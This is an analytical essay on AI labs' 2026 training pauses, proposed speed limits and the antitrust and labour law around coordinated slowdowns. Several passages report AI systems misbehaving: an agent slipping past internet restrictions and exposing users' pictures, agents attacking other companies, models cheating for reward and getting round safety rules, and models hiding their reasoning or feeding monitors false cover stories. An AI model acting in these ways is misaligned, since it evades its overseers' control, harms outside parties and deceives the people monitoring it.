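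Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to sell shares. Such a company might gain from a joint slowdown that kept every company in its current place in the race. Karpf's objection applies mainly to the second step, where companies would set limits together, because outside evaluators make self-policing harder.

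### What the companies did

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had described several changes in their own conduct:

| When | Company | What it did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | To strengthen its safeguards |
| August | OpenAI | Held back larger training runs and delayed Astra by some weeks | New safety requirements and Astra's hacking abilities |
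| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable model | A series of security incidents |
| From September | Anthropic | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | To let outsiders check its promises |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | To take a first step towards a speed limit |

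OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the fullest account of the summer pause. During the two weeks, the company improved its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter rules but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, one of which it restarted on 28 August. The pause covered only some aspects of training, as Forlini (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

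Anthropic at first saw no need to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The article reported that neither company was stopping as of August.

OpenAI disclosed its September pause only at the end of November. If rivals didn't know about the pause before then, it couldn't have encouraged them to slow down too. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article. In one of the incidents before the pause, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' pictures.

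Anthropic's delay is more interesting as evidence of voluntary restraint because Amodei said no incident or credible threat of one had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

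Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's leaders achieved a six-week delay without a walkout. In the toy model of a walkout, about a fifth of a lab's researchers would have to leave to delay a year-long project by that much.

The labs slowed some of the work on future models but kept selling better ones, so customers would hardly have noticed the change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

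The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, at least for now. If a new model would let researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, they lose less than three days of work at the old speed by waiting 14 days to use it. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days of work. The rule would therefore delay Anthropic's research most when AI was speeding it up most, which is sensible if the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. But the rule is experimental, and Anthropic can drop it.

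### Proposals for a shared limit

Pachocki suggested a more precise limit in November, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. It would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He expected new and unpredictable abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity fell to about 0.7. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading its written reasoning.

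This is much clearer than a promise to "slow down", but the number is hard to compare between labs. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that models process text in pieces called tokens, and that Anthropic's models divide the same text into more of them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100. If one divides it into 130 tokens, its error per token is 0.77. If the other divides it into 160, its error per token is 0.63, so it appears to have crossed the limit even though it predicts the passage no better.

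Measuring the error per character would solve that problem, but not two others that 凤凰网 describes. Perplexity doesn't fully capture what a model gains by reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a looser proposal on 30 November. They wanted to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with developers raising the limit as they became more confident about safety. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. In June OpenAI had insisted that governments decide the rules, but according to 凤凰网 the November essay did not mention government involvement or explain how anyone would enforce the limit.

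Hours earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had proposed a law with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The US government had also taken small steps by then. Amodei noted that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated measures similar to outside evaluators, and that the United States and China were setting up a hotline for AI incidents.

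### The dispute over unreleased models

Some employees thought these steps fell far short of what was needed. Mills reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

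The sources blamed two developments in particular. During reinforcement learning, more capable models find more ways to cheat for their reward, including by getting round safety rules. The strongest models had also begun to hide their reasoning or give monitors a false "cover story". One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the labs' existing methods.

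One proposal was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. This could prevent criminals from misusing them, but it might do little to slow automated AI research, because a lab could still use its best model internally to build a better one. Outsiders would also know less about what the labs had made. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

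The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even when this was expensive. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training stronger models, but neither said it would. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there was a serious dispute, but not how many people were on each side. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. The July statement shows how many people signed, but they agreed to so little that we can't tell how many would support keeping a model from the public.

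### Did the staff cause the slowdown?

*Pacing the Frontier* almost certainly didn't cause OpenAI's first pause. The day after the statement came out, Mowshowitz mentioned a recent podcast in which Altman had said OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. OpenAI also blamed the July incident for Astra's delay. "Everything was paused after Hugging Face," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), referring to one of the companies OpenAI's agents had attacked.

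But an incident can't stop a training run unless someone decides that it matters. A source told Axios that the hack had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling, and described "a lot of real concern" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Staff who already feared losing control of AI would have been more likely to treat the hack as a warning than as an ordinary software fault. Their concern may have strengthened OpenAI's response, even if that concern would have done little without the hack.

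The government was slowing releases before the staff asked it for anything. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays lasted about as long as the voluntary ones. They also gave companies less to lose by delaying later models themselves, if they expected officials to hold those models back anyway. OpenAI told the administration in advance that it planned to delay Astra.

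Public opinion is harder to separate from staff concern because staff helped to shape it. Altman's discussion of a joint pause and Amodei's first essay both came within four days of Coxon's resignation. Amodei had probably begun a long essay with a three-part plan before then, and he named the July incident, not Coxon, as one of his reasons. Still, Coxon's resignation gained an audience that more than a thousand signatures had not guaranteed, just as politicians were becoming more interested in regulating AI.

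Commercial interest explains the companies' statements better than it explains their delays. A leading lab could benefit from rules that slow everyone, so its support for such rules is weak evidence of its motives. It gains much less by slowing down alone, though the companies did have some business reasons to delay. OpenAI was short of computing power, and Anthropic spent part of its delay protecting model weights, which are among its most valuable property.

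Anthropic's six-week delay is the best candidate for restraint prompted by concern among the people building AI, since no incident had forced it and the company had the highest signing rate. But Amodei and several co-founders had signed the July statement themselves. Managers who share their staff's fears may slow down without pressure from them, and no published account describes a delay that staff won despite managers' opposition.

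Staff may have had more influence through their choice of employer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The claim supports his case for running a leading lab, so he has an obvious reason to believe it. If he is right, researchers can change a rival's behaviour without a strike. But this works only while the labs compete to hire them, and it favours practices a company can adopt without falling behind.

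## May competing researchers and companies lawfully agree to slow down?

An agreement among competitors to slow down is legally much riskier than a researcher's own decision to choose an employer for its safety practices. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, and AI companies compete largely on how fast their models improve.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most business, since even a contract to sell a house stops the seller from selling it to anyone else. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore held that Section 1 bans only unreasonable restraints, as *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) recounts.

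*Tracing the Evolving Scope of the Rule of Reason*, by Rooney, Fleming and Polizzano, describes the two ways courts usually decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, are always illegal, and the court doesn't consider excuses. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Lemly and Carrier (2025) show that courts have settled on different versions of this test, so even a lab that knows the rule of reason applies can't be sure how a judge would apply it.

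### Sharing findings, setting standards and halting training

If Anthropic discovered that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning and warned OpenAI, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because neither company would have agreed to sell less or charge more. The companies could easily explain the benefit of the warning. But it would be legally risky if it also revealed information they could use to avoid competing, such as a model's release date or planned price.

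Labs have been cautious even about this kind of sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, who testified that its members had not discussed how to counter foreign companies copying their models, "given existing antitrust concerns". OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

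A common testing standard would probably also fall under the rule of reason. Companies in many industries write standards together, but they can abuse the process. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. Google could easily afford a required AI test that cost $5 million, but the expense might keep a start-up out of the market. Labs could reduce the legal risk by letting smaller developers help write the standard and by letting each company decide how to respond to a failed test.

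An agreement to halt training is the hardest to defend. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that price-fixing and limits on output "are ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that labs in a coordinated pause would be promising their rivals not to build or sell new products for a time. If a court classed the pause as a limit on output, the agreement would be illegal per se, and evidence about extinction risk wouldn't help the labs.

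The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated-pausing scheme, a lab that independently decided to stop after a rival's model failed a test would face little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A contract in which all the labs promised to stop would carry the most. Felstead thinks labs would have a better defence if each hired the same auditor separately, though one lab's failed test would still take another lab's product off the market. Measures that let labs trust each other, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

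The labs could argue that a training halt doesn't limit output, since customers could still use every existing model. They could also cite the NCAA case, in which the Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't play without agreeing on some rules. But it would be hard for the labs to claim that frontier AI depends on an agreement about its pace, since companies already sell it without one.

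### Does safety count as a justification?

Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification may not protect an agreement between labs. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing to the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

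Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the labs. But this argument could also count against the labs, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and saving the lives of people who aren't customers is not obviously such an effect.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that antitrust experts disagree about this. One unnamed contributor thought the engineers' case arguably bars judges from weighing other benefits against a loss of competition, and feared that allowing this for AI would allow it for any fashionable social goal. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Both were predicting what courts would do, since no court has ruled on an AI pause.

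A company's lawyers can reasonably advise against a pause even if they expect to win any antitrust suit over it. Plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They filed the case within a week of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

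*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies made an illegal deal, mostly on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. The claimed harm is that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. A small loss to each customer could add up to large damages. In an invented example, if a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, the loss would be $60 million and the damages, at three times the loss, would be $180 million.

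The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

A plaintiff's first difficulty would be proving that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court has held that an antitrust case can't go ahead on similar behaviour by competitors alone, and that the complaint must also contain facts that suggest they agreed. The three executives who praised a rival's essay may have approved of it without agreeing to do anything. Amodei had committed Anthropic to using outside evaluators, but not to any particular pace of development. Still, the executives replied publicly on the same day, and a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an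 offer and acceptance.

The plaintiffs also say that the coordination began with the July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. This claim looks weaker because the statement was a request to the US government, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly try to persuade the government to act, even when the result would restrict competition. A judge might still accept the statement as background, so a lab's lawyers could now advise staff against signing another such statement.

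No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December. The companies kept releasing better models, which may make it harder for subscribers to show what they lost.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which it wouldn't need to join. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both could be right, since conversations about safety tests need much less legal protection than an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

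The response in Washington was hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, Huamani reports. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

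Critics of the big technology companies reached a similar conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could keep the leading labs ahead.

Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hardly any of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though most would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This is a convincing case against a broad exemption, but a less convincing one that labs need no help, because most joint safety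 work doesn't involve a pause, the kind of coordination existing rules are most likely to forbid.

### Are researchers allowed to do what companies can't?

Just Security cites a prediction, from a 2024 analysis, that without guidance in-house lawyers were unlikely to let rank-and-file staff at different labs communicate much. But researchers who act together as workers, rather than on behalf of their employers, have protections that companies lack.

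In 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, to a hatmakers' union that had organised a boycott. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce" and protects unions pursuing their legitimate aims. After courts interpreted that protection narrowly, Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which stops federal courts from banning most strikes. It covers disputes about the terms or conditions of employment, even when the people involved work for different employers in the same industry. In 1941 the Supreme Court read the Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together and held that a union is exempt from antitrust law if it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside labour.

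A conditional pledge signed by staff at several labs therefore starts from a much better legal position than the same pledge signed by the labs. Competition between the signers' employers would not by itself remove the exemption. But the staff pledge has two weaknesses.

Labour law may not protect researchers who refuse to work in order to make an AI company stop training a model, because what a company makes may not count as a condition of employment. The closest precedent concerns American dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act protected them from an injunction even though their motive was political. But their union and the employer were also disputing a no-strike clause in their contract, and most lab researchers have no union contract to dispute. In a separate case that year, the Court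 found that the same boycott broke another labour law because it harmed an importer who had no dispute with the union.

The other weakness is that support from company leaders, though it makes a slowdown easier to achieve, makes it harder to defend as workers' action. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that a New York electricians' union lost its antitrust exemption when it joined employers and manufacturers in shutting out competing goods. If chief executives signed a pledge to stop work, as some signed the July statement, a plaintiff could call it an agreement between companies disguised as a staff pledge.

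Researchers who lost the exemption could still argue that they were making a political protest. The Supreme Court has protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but it ruled against court-appointed lawyers in Washington who refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. Researchers who gave up pay to prevent a catastrophe would seem closer to the civil rights protesters. But no court has decided whether the reasoning in the Mississippi ruling covers highly paid staff who stop work at several competing companies at once.

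### Could a lab dismiss researchers for walking out?

An employer is more likely to fire researchers than to sue them for conspiracy. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the rights of seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop on their own initiative.

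The Act doesn't protect supervisors, who use their own judgement to direct or discipline other employees, or managers who make company policy. A junior engineer is probably covered, but the head of a training team may not be. The people who could do most to stop a training run are therefore among the least likely to be protected.

Whether the Act protects a protest also depends on its subject. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their contract dispute with the station. In 2004 the labour board that enforces the Act found that it did not protect nursing-home staff who reported excessive heat, because they were concerned for the residents rather than their own working conditions. A researcher who protests that a model could kill everyone might argue that the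 staff are also in danger. It is uncertain whether a judge would treat a danger to the whole world as a working condition, and the board's interpretation tends to change with its members.

Researchers would have a stronger case if they demanded something about their own jobs, such as a right to refuse work on systems they consider dangerous without losing pay or promotion. DeepMind's British staff have asked for a similar right. Demanding this right is much closer to negotiating an ordinary term of employment than demanding that the company cancel a model, although the right could have the same effect if enough people used it.

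Researchers could also lose their protection by choosing the wrong form of protest. The labour board and the courts generally don't protect partial strikes, in which people stay at work but refuse some of their duties. Coming to work and doing only safety research, the mildest way to keep the conditional pledge, is therefore legally riskier than walking out completely. Even if a walkout is protected, an American employer can usually hire permanent replacements unless the strike is about the employer's own illegal conduct. Strikers keep a claim to later vacancies, but a vacancy may come too late for someone on a work visa.

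### Europe and Britain

European law also treats joint research differently from joint restraint. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes an EU regulation under which research cooperation is most likely to bring progress if the companies contribute complementary skills. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Although labs that agreed to pause would be trying to prevent harm rather than withholding a public benefit as the carmakers did, the case shows that an agreement to limit technical development can break the law even without price-fixing.

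British law protects a union from liability for a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. DeepMind's staff would therefore be safer striking over their right to refuse projects than over Google's choice of military customers.

### Lawful ways to slow down

A lab can slow down on its own. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait need no antitrust waiver, provided it did not agree on them with a competitor. A conditional announcement is riskier because it could look like an offer. In June, for example, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, an American coupon publisher, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to propose a truce to its only rival. Labs would be safer announcing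 what they will do and why, without making it depend on a competitor's response.

Standards bodies can write tests and definitions. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, these letters and opinions often take months, which could be too long if researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1993 law on joint research, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would be little help with a pause.

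The agencies could publish general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent, and in 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, urged the agencies to cover AI safety. Guidance would reassure labs about federal enforcement, but it can't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

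If the government convened the talks, it could keep the labs' discussions to safety and away from prices, but its presence alone would not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Defense Production Act does give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement approved under it. The government used such agreements to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An administration that says the labs' request is an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to approve one for a slowdown.

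Congress could give much firmer protection. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced on 23 July, would cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI if they address a listed risk. These risks include a large loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such a risk. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Just Security considers abuse very unlikely under these conditions, but its contributors helped to develop the proposal. The word "only" could also hurt honest companies. A lab that was short of computing power when it joined a delay, as OpenAI was in September, would have to convince a court that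 the shortage wasn't one of its reasons.

A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a defined danger threshold would avoid most of these problems. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a binding rule aren't conspiring, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. Researchers from rival labs can campaign together for such a law with much less legal risk than if they agreed to stop work.
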